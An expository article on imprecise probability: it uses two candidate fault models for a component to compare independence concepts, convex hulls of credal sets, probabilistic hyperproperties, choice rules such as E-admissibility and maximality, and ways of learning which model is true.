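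If two quantities have zero covariance under each of two models, their covariance under a mixture with weights λ and 1−λ is λ(1−λ) times the product of the differences in their means. For the two parts, with λ = ½, this is ¼ × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. When 0 < λ < 1, the covariance is zero only if the models agree on the mean of at least one quantity. More generally, de Campos and Moral (2013), in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities*, state that if two variables are independent under every member of a convex set, the set contains only one distribution for at least one of the variables. So when both fault probabilities are uncertain, a convex set can't represent two faults as independent by making them independent under every member.

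Researchers have proposed several definitions of independence for sets of models. The table applies five of them to two parts from one line.

| Definition | Requirement | Do the two parts meet it? | Does taking the hull preserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence in every model | Every model in the set makes the parts independent | Yes | Not in general |
| Strong independence | Every extreme point makes the parts independent | Yes | Yes |
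| Factorization of the whole set | The hull is that of all products of a model for one part with a model for the other | No, since A never goes with B | Yes |
| Epistemic independence | Learning about either part leaves all bounds for the other unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Kuznetsov independence | Multiplying the bounds for a gamble on each part gives the bounds for their product | No | Yes |

The last four definitions depend only on extreme points or on upper and lower expectations, so they give the same result for a closed set and its hull. This is convenient, but it limits what they guarantee. Suppose the supplier adds a third possibility, in which a fair coin decides which line fills each box. Under that candidate, two parts from the same box are dependent, and both are faulty with probability 0.41. The extreme points are still A and B, so strong independence still holds. An engineer who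 took it to mean that the parts are independent under every candidate would be wrong. If independence were instead required under every model in the hull, the original pair would fail, even though the parts are independent under both A and B.

Epistemic independence holds because, after a fault in the first part, the fault probability of the second is still 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B, so the bounds don't move. Yet the fault was nine times as probable under B. De Campos and Moral explain that applying Bayes' rule to each model separately discards the observation's probability under that model, which is the evidence about the models. They define a stricter condition that keeps those probabilities, and the two parts fail it. They also prove that the whole set factorizes if and only if it satisfies both this condition and strong independence.

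Their clearest example corresponds to one line that never makes faulty parts and another that makes only faulty ones. Two parts from the same line are independent within each model because nothing about them is uncertain, but inspecting one reveals the state of the other. Epistemic independence fails because finding one faulty part changes the bounds on the probability that the other is faulty from 0 and 1 to exactly 1.

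Cozman attributes the last definition in the table to Kuznetsov, and it shows how much information about the pair remains in the hull. Y is 1 if the second part has a fault and 0 otherwise. The gambles X − ½ and Y − ½ each have expected values between −0.4 and 0.4, and multiplying those intervals gives −0.16 to 0.16. But the product (X − ½)(Y − ½) has expected value 0.16 under both A and B, and therefore throughout the hull. So upper expectations over both parts still reflect the fact that one line made them. They also give the right bound for an engineer who uses one part as a backup for the other, since the upper probability that both fail is 0.81 with or without the mixtures.

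### Gaps between the candidates

The hull also erases the gap in "the fault probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8". An engineer needs that gap to sort lines into good and bad with a few tests. Suppose the rule is to test five parts and go with the majority. If the fault probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8, the majority is wrong less than 6% of the time. If it is just under 0.5, the majority is wrong almost half the time. An engineer who checked the rule against the hull would therefore reject it because of lines that don't exist.

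The hull can also give false assurance. If a designer needs a part that fails about half the time, perhaps to use as a source of random bits, the hull will contain a suitable model even though no part in the warehouse fails at that rate.

### Comparisons between runs

Some requirements, called *probabilistic hyperproperties*, compare the probabilities of what happens in different runs of a system. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and prints an error message whenever the component has a fault. A security reviewer wants the message to be equally likely for either value of the secret, so that nobody can learn the secret from it.

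The component doesn't respond to the secret, so the probabilities of a message for the two secrets are (0.1, 0.1) under A and (0.9, 0.9) under B. Every mixture of these whole models also gives equal probabilities, such as (0.5, 0.5), because the difference between the two probabilities is linear in the model. The hull therefore preserves the guarantee exactly.

The guarantee disappears if the reviewer summarizes each secret separately. Each summary then gives a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and together they allow the combination (0.1, 0.9), in which the message reveals a lot about the secret. This is a false alarm caused by using line A for one secret and line B for the other, rather than by mixing. The original pair of models rules out that combination.

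The same thing happens when one reverses time. A Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, is reversible if every sequence of states is as likely forwards as backwards. Škulj extends the idea to sets of joint distributions for two successive states. A set is symmetric if it contains the reverse of each of its members. Taking the hull preserves this symmetry, but describing the current state and the transitions by separate sets does not. In a two-state example, the probability of the first state lies between 0.42 and 0.56. Reversing the transitions and recombining them freely with the allowed state probabilities gives a value of 0.39, which is below this range.

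Much of the work on probabilistic hyperproperties concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), systems that combine random moves between states with choices among actions. A *scheduler* is a rule for choosing actions, and each scheduler turns the MDP into one model. No algorithm can check every probabilistic hyperproperty of every MDP. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) identify a more manageable class of properties, which are comparisons between the probabilities of reaching particular states.

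*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) extends the methods to comparisons of what happens infinitely often. Its example is a ring of processes that pass tokens to their neighbours and merge them when they meet. The usual test checks whether the ring ends up with a single token, which it still does if one process breaks and never passes its token on. Comparing how likely each process is to hold the token infinitely often detects the fault.

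A lemma in the 2025 paper applies to the secret bit. If the two secrets correspond to two starting states, requiring equality under every scheduler, with the same one used for both secrets, is as demanding as allowing a separate scheduler for each secret, because a scheduler with memory can behave differently depending on where a run began. That requirement is right if an attacker can choose the component after seeing the secret, but it produces the same false alarm as the separate summaries if the component was fitted before the secret existed.

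Both papers also examine von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one. It flips the coin twice, returns the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. If tests of the component replace the flips, "fault, then no fault" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under A and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under B, and the reverse order has the same probability. The method is therefore fair under both models and under any mixture of them over whole runs. But if the line can change between tests, the first part may come from A and the second from B. The two orders then have probabilities 0.01 and 0.81 respectively, and the method returns "no fault" about 99% of the time.

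Mixing has a smaller effect when the models are closer together. For a coin whose bias can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from flip to flip, Gerlach and colleagues verify automatically that the two probabilities can differ, but never by more than 0.05.

Gerlach and colleagues (2026) distinguish two readings of a chain whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals. The static reading fixes each state's probabilities once, while the dynamic reading allows them to change at every visit. Their algorithms apply to the dynamic reading. Von Neumann's method need not be exactly fair under either reading, because the first and second flips occur in different states, which can have different biases.

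When a requirement is met if *some* model makes two probabilities equal, mixing can produce false assurance. Suppose a designer asks whether any model makes a fault exactly as likely as no fault. Neither A nor B does, but a scheduler that chooses between them with a fair coin does. Gerlach and colleagues use such randomized schedulers to simplify the question. They compute the smallest and largest possible difference between the two probabilities, and if zero lies between these, some mixture makes the probabilities equal.

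If the scheduler can use neither randomization nor memory, the endpoints are no longer enough to determine whether it can make the probabilities equal. The 2025 paper proves that finding an equalizing scheduler is NP-complete in this case, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof encodes the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, using probabilities that are equal only if the scheduler follows such a route.

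Checking for a gap between two probabilities is hard even when schedulers can randomize. The 2026 paper includes a comparison that requires two probabilities to differ by more than ε. This is a disjunction, because either probability can be the larger one. Each alternative is convex, but k such requirements can produce up to 2^k combinations. Gerlach and colleagues find that checking conjunctions that include this comparison is NP-complete, even if every probability is that of reaching the same target and the system never leaves the target once it arrives.

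## Choosing among several options when the models disagree

Someone can be sure that a safe option is not the best without knowing which other option is better. This belief is a disjunction, like the requirement that two probabilities differ, and it can be lost when the convex hull replaces the original set. The loss requires at least three options, because with two there is only one alternative that could be better.

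### A safe option between two bets

Suppose an engineer can choose one of three options before a single test of the component.

| Option | Expected value under A | Expected value under B | At fault probability t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive 1 if there is a fault | 0.1 | 0.9 | t |
| Receive 1 if there is no fault | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 − t |
| Receive 0.6 for certain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

E-admissibility, the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, requires an option to be best under at least one model. If the models are A and B, the rule accepts both bets and rejects the safe option, because under each model one of the bets is worth 0.9. If the models are the whole hull, the rule also accepts the safe option, because its value of 0.6 is the highest when t is between 0.4 and 0.6. A single choice among three options therefore distinguishes "A or B" from "A, B or any mixture", which no collection of upper expectations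 can do.

The other rules give the same answer for the pair as for the hull. Maximality keeps all three options, because the safe option beats the bet on a fault under A and the bet on no fault under B. Maximin picks the safe option, whose worst case is 0.6, compared with 0.1 for either bet. Minimax regret also picks the safe option, whose worst-case regret is 0.3, compared with 0.8 for either bet.

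The hull changes the verdict only if the safe payment is at least 0.5 and less than 0.9. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2010), in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, discuss a safe payment of 0.4, which is not the best option at any fault probability. They connect this to Pearce's theorem that if an option is not the best under any distribution, some randomized combination of the available options beats it in every state. For a payment of 0.4, the combination is a fair coin toss between the two bets, which has an expected value of 0.5 whether or not there is a fault.

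No random mix of the bets beats a payment of 0.6 under both models, because its expected values under A and B always average 0.5. E-admissibility still rejects the safe option for the pair, but only because each model favours one of the bets. The models favour different bets, and the engineer doesn't know which model is true.

### A menu that tests for one model

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that this method can determine whether any given model belongs to the set of models. For every distribution p over finitely many states, there is a finite menu on which E-admissibility accepts all the options exactly when p is in the set.

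With two states, the construction needs three options. Let s be the fault probability under p, and suppose that s is above 0 and at most 1/2. (For larger s, swap the roles of "fault" and "no fault".) The menu consists of

- a payment of s for certain;
- a ticket that pays 1 if there is a fault;
- a ticket that pays s/(1−s) if there is no fault.

Under p, each option has expected value s. Under a model with a fault probability t greater than s, the first ticket is worth t, which is more than the certain payment. If t is less than s, the second ticket is worth s(1−t)/(1−s), which is also more than s. The certain payment is therefore among the best options only under p.

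Both directions of the theorem follow. If p is in the set, all three options tie for best under p, so E-admissibility accepts them all. Conversely, if E-admissibility accepts all three, the certain payment is best under some model in the set, and that model must be p.

For s = 0.5, the menu is the engineer's original with the safe payment lowered from 0.6 to 0.5. E-admissibility rejects the safe payment if the supplier has only production lines A and B, but accepts it if there is also a third line with fault probability 0.5. For s = 0.3, the tickets pay 1 and 3/7. The second ticket is worth about 0.39 under A and the first is worth 0.9 under B, so the rule correctly rejects the safe payment of 0.3.

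Two options are enough for a model that rules out faults: a certain payment of 1 and a ticket that pays 1 if there is no fault. The ticket is as good as the certain payment only if a fault has probability 0.

The general construction uses one ticket per state. Let m be the smallest positive probability that p gives to any state. The certain payment is m, and the ticket for a state with probability p_j > 0 pays m/p_j in that state and nothing elsewhere. If p gives a state probability 0, its ticket pays 1 in that state and m in all others. Every option is worth m under p. Any other distribution q must give some state more probability than p does, and the ticket for that state is then worth more than m. (If p is certain of one state, m is 1 and the argument is the one for the two-option menu.)

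Two different sets of models therefore always lead to different choices from some menu of options, even if the sets are not closed or convex. One can build such a menu from a model that belongs to only one of the sets. So the consensus in favour of convex sets that Cozman reports is reasonable only if behaviour means choices between two options at a time. Otherwise, three options are enough to refute it.

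The theorem's menus are fragile in practice because they depend on exact ties. Raising the safe payment slightly makes the test less precise but more robust. With a safe payment of 0.6, for example, the menu tests whether the set contains any fault probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The test also requires the full list of options a person finds acceptable, because an engineer who bets on a fault may also find the safe payment acceptable.

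E-admissibility can even distinguish between convex sets that pairwise comparisons cannot. Schervish and colleagues describe a convex set of distributions over three states and a menu of three options. The first option pays 0.2 for certain, the second pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, and the third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. Within the set, the third option is among the best only under the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), where all three tie. Adding or removing this boundary point changes whether the third option is E-admissible, but doesn't change any comparison between two options.

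### Paying for a weather report

Seidenfeld and colleagues argue against convexity with a medical example. A doctor must treat a patient who may have an allergy. Treatment 1 works if the patient has no allergy, and treatment 2 works if the patient has one. The doctor can also pay 0.01 for a weather report and use treatment 1 if it is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny. Two experts give different probabilities for the four possible states.

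| State | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture | Payoff of treatment 1 | Payoff of treatment 2 | Payoff of choosing by weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, sunny | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Allergy, cloudy | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 | −0.01 |
| No allergy, sunny | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| No allergy, cloudy | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

Expert 1 assigns probability 0.4 to the allergy and 0.2 to sunshine. Expert 2 assigns 0.6 and 0.8. Both experts treat the allergy and the weather as independent, so neither sees any point in consulting the weather.

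| Option | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Choosing by weather | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

E-admissibility rejects the weather plan when the set contains only the two experts. It accepts the plan when the set is their hull, because the plan is best under every mixture that gives each expert a weight of at least 1/4. Under the even mixture, the report would be worth buying at a price of up to 0.06, because mixing makes the two events dependent, as it did for two parts from one line, and sunshine raises the probability of an allergy from 0.5 to 0.56.

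Whether this is a defect of the hull depends on what the two distributions represent. If they are just two people's opinions, paying for the report seems foolish, because a correct weather forecast is little evidence of good medical judgement. But if exactly one of the distributions is true, sunshine is evidence about which one.

The component is an example of the second kind. Suppose the engineer has two parts from the same line and must bet on whether the second has a fault. Testing the first part costs 0.01, and the engineer can then bet that the second will give the same result. The parts agree with probability 0.82 under both A and B, so this plan is worth 0.81 in either case. Betting without the test is worth 0.9 if the engineer guesses the line correctly and 0.1 otherwise.

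E-admissibility for {A, B} rejects the test, because under each model one of the untested bets is worth 0.9. For the hull it accepts the test, which is the more sensible verdict for an engineer who doesn't know the line. The weather example has the same structure, but there the hull seems to give the worse answer.

### Irrelevance as a rule about choices

De Bock and De Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, turn the weather example into a general definition. One event is irrelevant to another if it is never worth paying to choose between two gambles on the second according to whether the first occurs. The choice rule must reject every such plan, for any two gambles and any positive fee.

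They prove that, under E-admissibility, this requirement holds exactly when the two events are independent under every model in the set. The one definition of independence that the convex hull generally does not preserve can therefore be interpreted in terms of choices.

The requirement is much stricter under maximality. The second event must have a single exact probability unless the first is certain or impossible. In the medical example, expert 1 ranks treatment 1 above the weather plan and the weather plan above treatment 2, while expert 2 ranks them in the reverse order. Neither treatment beats the plan according to both experts, so maximality keeps the plan, with or without the hull. It could reject every plan of this kind only if the models never disagreed about the treatments.

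De Bock and De Cooman derive an argument for E-admissibility from this. They believe that a coin flip in Ghent is irrelevant to whether Seidenfeld will have pickled herring for breakfast tomorrow. Suppose someone shares that belief, expresses it through the requirement, and would bet both on and against heads at some positive rate. Given some general conditions on rational choice, they must then use E-admissibility for bets on the breakfast. Almost everyone can name an irrelevant coin flip, so the argument would apply very widely.

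They also doubt the requirement. At least one of the two authors isn't convinced that, when someone cannot rank two gambles, a plan combining them must be worse than one of the two. The component example supports this doubt. Its two parts are independent under each model, so the requirement would forbid paying anything to test the first part. The requirement makes sense for an irrelevant observation, such as a coin flip in another city, but not for observations that help identify the true model.

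### The dispute over convexity

Levi and Walley both work with convex sets, but for different reasons. Levi treats the distributions in a set as sides in an unresolved conflict and regards any weighted compromise between them as a permissible resolution. If a compromise is permissible, so is an option that is best under it. Walley's buying and selling prices determine only a closed convex set, and he chooses among options by maximality, which uses no information beyond those prices.

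Schervish and colleagues restate Walley's theorem that E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options if the set of models is closed and convex and the person may randomize freely. When both conditions hold, choices from larger menus add no information to pairwise comparisons.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, reject convexity. One of their examples is a die that the manufacturer has biased by 1/12, either towards 1 at the expense of 2 or the reverse, so the probability of rolling a 1 is either 1/12 or 3/12. They concede that any betting rate between these is reasonable for a single roll. Over a long series, however, only one of the two extremes breaks even.

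They also object that the hull makes people needlessly indecisive. Their example resembles the safe payment of 0.6: an action is not best under either of two distributions, but is best under an even mixture of the two.

Kyburg and Pittarelli's most ambitious argument is an analogue of the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. They say that an agent is "booked in expectation" if, given its own beliefs, its long-run expected gain is negative whatever is true.

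Suppose an agent believes that tosses of a coin are independent and that the probability of heads, p, is between 0.1 and 0.5. For two tosses, the agent adopts the even mixture of the distributions for p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. Under this mixture, two heads have probability 0.13, and heads followed by tails has probability 0.17. The agent therefore considers it fair to buy a $13 ticket that pays $100 on two heads, and to sell a $25.50 ticket that pays $150 on heads followed by tails.

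| Result of the two tosses | Agent's gain on the ticket bought | Agent's gain on the ticket sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | $87.00 | $25.50 | $112.50 |
| Heads, tails | −$13.00 | −$124.50 | −$137.50 |
| Tails, heads | −$13.00 | $25.50 | $12.50 |
| Tails, tails | −$13.00 | $25.50 | $12.50 |

If the true probability of heads is p, the agent's expected gain in dollars is 250p² − 150p + 12.5. This is 0 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and negative in between, with a loss of $10 at p = 0.3. The opponent can arrange this without private information about the coin.

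The calculation is correct, but it shows less than a Dutch book would, because the agent still wins $112.50 if both tosses land heads. Schervish and colleagues prove that no finite collection of bets leads to a sure loss if maximin, maximality or E-admissibility requires the agent to accept each bet rather than not bet. Their proof needs only one distribution from the agent's set. If the bets together lost money in every state, at least one of them would have a negative expected value under that distribution, and none of the three rules would require the agent to accept it.

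The argument also applies only to an agent who picks one distribution from the hull and trades at its prices. An agent who used the lower and upper expectations instead would pay at most $1 for the first ticket and charge at least $37.50 for the second, so would decline both trades.

The argument also doesn't work against mixtures of a short list of models. If bets are fair under an even mixture of A and B, the agent's expected gains under A and B sum to zero, so they can't both be negative. The coin example avoids this limit because the agent also believes that p could be 0.3. The mixture of the two extremes makes the tosses dependent, and the bets exploit this dependence. The argument is therefore a good reason not to replace a family of independent models with one of its mixtures, but not a reason for someone who believes only "A or B" to avoid the hull.

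In their later paper, *Set-based bayesianism* (1996), Kyburg and Pittarelli keep Levi's decision rule, E-admissibility, but drop the requirement of convexity. They show that the rule also applies to nonconvex sets.

### One plan or two decisions

Seidenfeld and colleagues note that their weather example depends on how the doctor's choice is framed. In the version above, the doctor commits in advance to a complete plan, including what to do in each kind of weather. In a sequential version, the doctor first decides whether to pay for the report and chooses a treatment only after reading it. Under the sequential rules that Seidenfeld and colleagues endorse, and believe Levi endorses too, paying for the report is inadmissible whether or not the set is convex.

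After a report of sunshine, expert 1 still assigns the allergy a probability of 0.4, expert 2 still assigns it 0.6, and every mixture gives a value in between. Both treatments remain acceptable, so the doctor is still undecided and has lost 0.01. The example is therefore an argument against the convex hull only if the doctor can be held to a plan.

This reply would also make it worthless to test the first of the engineer's two parts, since that test doesn't change the bounds for the second part either. It keeps Levi from paying for irrelevant information by ignoring what an observation reveals about the models.

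### The case for the safe option

E-admissibility is open to a different objection on the engineer's original menu. If A and B are the only models, an engineer who follows the rule must give up a certain 0.6 for a bet that may be worth only 0.1. Under maximin, the engineer would take the certain payment.

Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, uses a similar menu to argue for maximality over E-admissibility. A coin has an unknown bias. One bet wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, a second does the reverse, and the third option is not to bet. E-admissibility permits not betting when either bet is the only alternative, but rules it out when both bets are available. Bradley finds this hard to justify, much as it would be odd to be willing to order steak when the only alternative is fish, or when it is chicken, but to refuse it when all three are on the menu.

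The safe payment of 0.6 is acceptable against the bet on a fault because A might be true, and against the bet on no fault because B might be. When both bets are available, the payment would have to be the best option under a single model, and it is not the best under either. For {A, B}, an option is E-admissible if someone who knew the true line might choose it. This standard is useful for judging a decision afterwards, but poor for an engineer who has to act without knowing the line.

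Levi's partial answer relies on convexity. He first keeps only the E-admissible options, then uses maximin to break ties among them. If the set is the hull, the safe 0.6 is E-admissible and then wins because it has the best worst case. If the set is just {A, B}, the first step eliminates the safe option, so maximin is never applied to it. Taking the hull therefore makes the safe payment the choice under Levi's rule in exactly the cases where no randomized bet beats it.

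Applying maximin to the E-admissible options can also let an option that isn't chosen change the choice. In another of Bradley's examples, the first option pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the second pays £3 either way. If the coin's bias is completely unknown, both are E-admissible and maximin picks the second. A third option loses £1 on heads and wins £8 on tails. Once it is added, the second is no longer best under any bias, so it is ruled out, and maximin picks the first over the third.

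### What choice functions add

A *choice function* takes any finite menu of options and returns those that remain acceptable. Given a set of models, maximin, maximality and E-admissibility each define a choice function. A choice function can hold more information than a list of pairwise preferences, because it can reject an option from a menu without identifying a better one.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) defines rejecting an option as holding that at least one of the others is better, without having to know which. When E-admissibility rejects the safe 0.6 in favor of {A, B}, it means that either the bet on a fault or the bet on no fault is better. Pairwise preferences can express that several such claims are all true, but not that at least one of two claims is true. An upper expectation has the same limitation.

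In *Connecting Choice Functions and Sets of Desirable Gambles*, Van Camp, De Cooman and Quaeghebeur show that each choice function meeting their conditions determines one pairwise preference relation, but many choice functions can share the same relation. They identify the most cautious of these, which rejects an option only if a single alternative beats it. Applied to the component's pairwise preferences, it would keep the safe 0.6, because the information that one of the bets must be better has been lost and can't be recovered from those preferences.

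Choice functions also make it possible to compare the rules by general conditions instead of examples.

| Condition | Maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding options never makes a rejected option acceptable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An option acceptable in two menus is acceptable when they are combined | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixing every option with the same gamble, in the same proportion, changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
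| An option rejected when randomizing is allowed is also rejected when it isn't | No | No | Yes |

The component example also shows the failure of maximin in the third row. Under maximin, the engineer prefers a certain 0.2 to the bet on a fault, whose worst-case expected value is 0.1. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the engineer receives the chosen option or the bet on no fault. Choosing the bet on a fault then gives an expected value of 0.5 under every model, while choosing the certain 0.2 gives a worst-case expected value of 0.15, so the preference reverses.

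The last row is the *mixing* condition, which Seidenfeld and colleagues include among their axioms for choice functions. Bradley rejects it, arguing that options not on the menu should not affect the choice. For example, when the safe payment is 0.4, the condition requires an engineer to reject it because a coin toss between the bets would be better, even if the engineer has no way to randomize.

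De Bock proves that this disagreement is unavoidable. He calls choice functions that satisfy certain basic conditions "Archimedean". The Archimedean choice functions that also satisfy the mixing condition are exactly those that come from E-admissibility with some set of models. Those that instead satisfy the condition that pairwise comparisons settle every choice are exactly the ones that come from maximality. A choice function satisfies both the mixing and pairwise conditions only if it maximizes expected value under a single distribution, so anyone who keeps more than one model must give up one of these two conditions.

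The Archimedean conditions include the requirement that if one option is better than another, it remains better after the person pays some sufficiently small fee for it. De Bock's version doesn't require the person to know how small. This matters for someone who believes only that a coin is unfair, and so allows every probability of heads except 1/2. Given a bet on heads, a bet on tails and a certain payment of 0.5, that person can be sure that one of the bets is better than the certain payment. But they can't be sure of any particular margin, because if the certain payment were 0.501, it would be better than either bet if the coin were very nearly fair.

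De Bock and De Cooman had proposed an earlier version of the requirement with a fixed margin, which covered only closed sets of models and so excluded the belief that the coin is unfair. The closed convex hull cannot express this belief either, since it contains every probability from 0 to 1, including that of a fair coin. De Bock's version allows the belief, which can be expressed exactly using the menu with a guaranteed 0.5.

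A complete choice function covers infinitely many menus, so no one could be asked about all of them. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) addresses the practical case where only finitely many choices are available as evidence.

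## Learning from data which model is true

An engineer has several parts that all came from line A or all came from line B. About one part in ten is faulty if they came from A, and about nine in ten if they came from B, so the engineer can usually find out which line it was by testing some of them. Some summaries of the engineer's uncertainty preserve this ability to learn, and others destroy it. Letting the model change between tests impairs learning more than adding mixtures does.

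### Ten tests

A *whole-run summary* is an upper expectation over entire series of tests, where one model governs each series throughout. A *step-by-step summary* is a separate upper expectation for each test. It allows the fault probability at each test to be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever it was at the test before.

Suppose the engineer tests ten parts. Finding three to seven faults would be surprising if one line made all the parts, but not if the line can change.

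| What governs the ten tests | Highest probability of 3 to 7 faults |
|---|---|
| A throughout, or B throughout | 0.07 |
| Any mixture of "always A" and "always B" | 0.07 |
| A fair coin chooses the line afresh for each part | 0.89 |
| Five parts come from A and five from B | 0.99 |
| Someone chooses the line for each part after seeing the earlier results | above 0.9999 |

The first two rows agree because the hull of the two whole-run models contains only mixtures of "always A" and "always B". In such a mixture, the line is chosen at random once and then stays the same. The probability of three to seven faults is 0.07 under both models, so it is also 0.07 under every mixture of them.

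The coin in the third row is a different model and lies outside that hull. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing exchangeability* against confusing it with an equal mixture of the whole-run models.

The fourth row involves no mixing, since each part comes from a known line. Switching alone raises the probability from 0.07 to 0.99. A step-by-step summary permits all the models in the table, so its upper probability is the one in the last row.

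The whole-run hull therefore preserves the hypothesis "A or B". Every model in that hull assigns probability 1 to the claim that the long-run fault frequency is either 0.1 or 0.9, so the claim's lower probability is 1, compared with 0 in the step-by-step summary.

Adding whole-run mixtures also loses no evidence. In a single series, one line makes all the parts whether or not a coin was used to choose the line, so we can't tell from the results whether there was a coin. Ramdas and colleagues point out more generally that testing a set of constant-probability models against their own mixtures is futile.

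### When neither model is right

Suppose half the parts in a long series are faulty. This result refutes "A or B", because both models and all their whole-run mixtures make it extremely improbable. The engineer should suspect that the list of models is wrong. Perhaps the supplier fills each box from both lines, or has a third line.

A step-by-step summary gives no such warning, because a frequency of one half is an ordinary result when the line can change. Only a frequency below 0.1 or above 0.9 would count against it. An engineer who relied on this summary would keep quoting the same bounds, which might still be correct, but would miss good evidence against the assumption that each batch comes from one line.

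Ramdas and colleagues study tests that remain valid even if the analyst looks at the data after every observation and stops at will. Their methods give a simple check on "A or B". Let C be the model in which each part independently has a fault with probability 0.5. After each test, the engineer divides the probability of the results so far under C by their probability under A, does the same for B, and keeps the smaller ratio.

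This smaller ratio is an *e-process*, a running score whose expected value is at most 1 under every model on the list, whenever the engineer chooses to stop. If A or B is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Each pair of one fault and one sound part multiplies both ratios by 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, so three faults in six tests give a score of 21.4, enough to reject "A or B" at the 5% level. The check is equally valid for the whole-run hull, because the chance of a false alarm under a mixture is a weighted average of the chances under A and B.

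A more familiar kind of test would fail here. In that test, a gambler with limited capital bets on each result, and a large profit counts as evidence against the list. For the test to be valid, no bet may have a positive expected gain under A or under B. Expected gain is linear in the fault probability, so the allowed bets have no positive expected gain at any probability in between either, and the gambler can't expect to make money if the true probability is 0.5.

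Ramdas and colleagues prove that, in general, a capital process of this kind, called a nonnegative supermartingale, has no power against any model in the list's fork-convex hull, which is the set behind a step-by-step summary. (Economists and operations researchers call a closely related condition *rectangularity*.) If the list contains every constant fault probability from 0 to 1, its fork-convex hull contains every possible distribution over sequences of results, so the gambler can't detect anything.

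The e-process avoids this problem because its value is the smaller capital of two gamblers, one betting against A and the other against B. Each gambler's bets have to be fair under only one model, so both gamblers can gain capital when neither model is true. The engineer still has to choose an alternative to bet on, such as C, and no choice detects every error. For instance, if only the first part came from another line, no amount of later testing would reliably reveal it.

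### Why the bounds may never narrow

Keeping A and B as models of the whole run preserves the evidence about them, but an engineer can still fail to use it. Suppose 90 of 100 parts have faults, a result 9^80 times as probable under B as under A. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the probability that the next part has a fault still ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, as it did after a single fault, because neither model's prediction depends on earlier results.

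The hull gives the same range. Most mixtures move close to B after so many faults, but some mixture always starts with enough weight on A to stay near 0.1. Cheng (2023), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, notes that when every model treats the trials as independent, this way of updating leads to the same worst-case decision as ignoring the data. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, similarly objects that people who update this way cannot infer which of their models is right.

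The problem is that A and B have no weights at all. An engineer who says that each has a prior probability of at least 0.01 can learn quickly. Once faulty parts outnumber sound ones by four, the odds of B against A have grown by a factor of 9^4, or 6,561. The probability of B is then at least 0.985, even under the prior most favourable to A, and the next part has a fault with probability at least 0.888. But this engineer has claimed more than "A or B", because the claim rules out priors that give one line a probability above 0.99.

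Weights don't solve every problem of this kind. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a paper on minimax regret, describes a decision maker who knows neither the state of the world nor how informative the signals about it are. The paper finds that learning fails even with unlimited data, because an adversarial nature can choose signals whose precision approaches zero. For the component, this would be like a fault sensor that might become no better than a coin toss.

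### Discarding unlikely models

Another way to learn is to drop the models that explain the data badly. Under Kovach's *partial Bayesian updating*, a person keeps the models that give the observation a high enough probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. The two extreme cases are the generalized Bayes rule, which keeps every model, and maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the models that give the observation the highest probability.

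Between these extremes, the result can depend on whether the person starts with a list or its hull. Suppose the data have probability 1 under one model and 0.4 under another, and a model is kept if it gives the data at least half the highest probability in the set. Someone who starts with the list of two keeps only the first model. Someone who starts with the hull also keeps some mixtures, because a mixture with weight w on the second model gives the data probability 1 − 0.6w, which is at least 0.5 when w is at most 5/6. Bayes' rule then reduces a weight of 5/6 to (0.4 × 5/6)/0.5, or 2/3. The person who started with the list is now certain of the first model, while the person who started with the hull still allows the second a probability of up to 2/3, although their upper expectations were identical before the data arrived.

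For the component, the difference soon becomes small. After one fault, the list contains only B, and the probability that the next part has a fault is exactly 0.9. With the hull, that probability lies between 0.8 and 0.9 after one fault and between 0.89 and 0.9 after two.

The hull even has an advantage here, because it changes less abruptly near the cut-off. The second model would stay on the list in full if its likelihood were 0.51, but would be removed at 0.49. With the hull, the same difference would lower the model's greatest possible weight only from 1 to 0.96. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* mentions hard thresholds and the selection of a single best model as typical causes of sudden jumps in updated credal sets. The hull is therefore better for someone who distrusts the exact cut-off, although the list is better for reaching a firm conclusion.

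A stricter threshold makes it safer to discard models. Suppose the engineer drops A only when the results are at least 20 times as probable under B. This happens once faults outnumber sound parts by two, since the ratio is then 81. If A is true, the chance of ever dropping it is 1/81, or about 1.2%.

This protection depends on having few models. Cheng shows that likelihood rules can fail badly when the set contains models whose probabilities change between trials. In Cheng's example, Netflix is deciding how to recommend a film. Either every user likes it with probability 1/3, or each user likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, and these two values can be distributed among users in any pattern.

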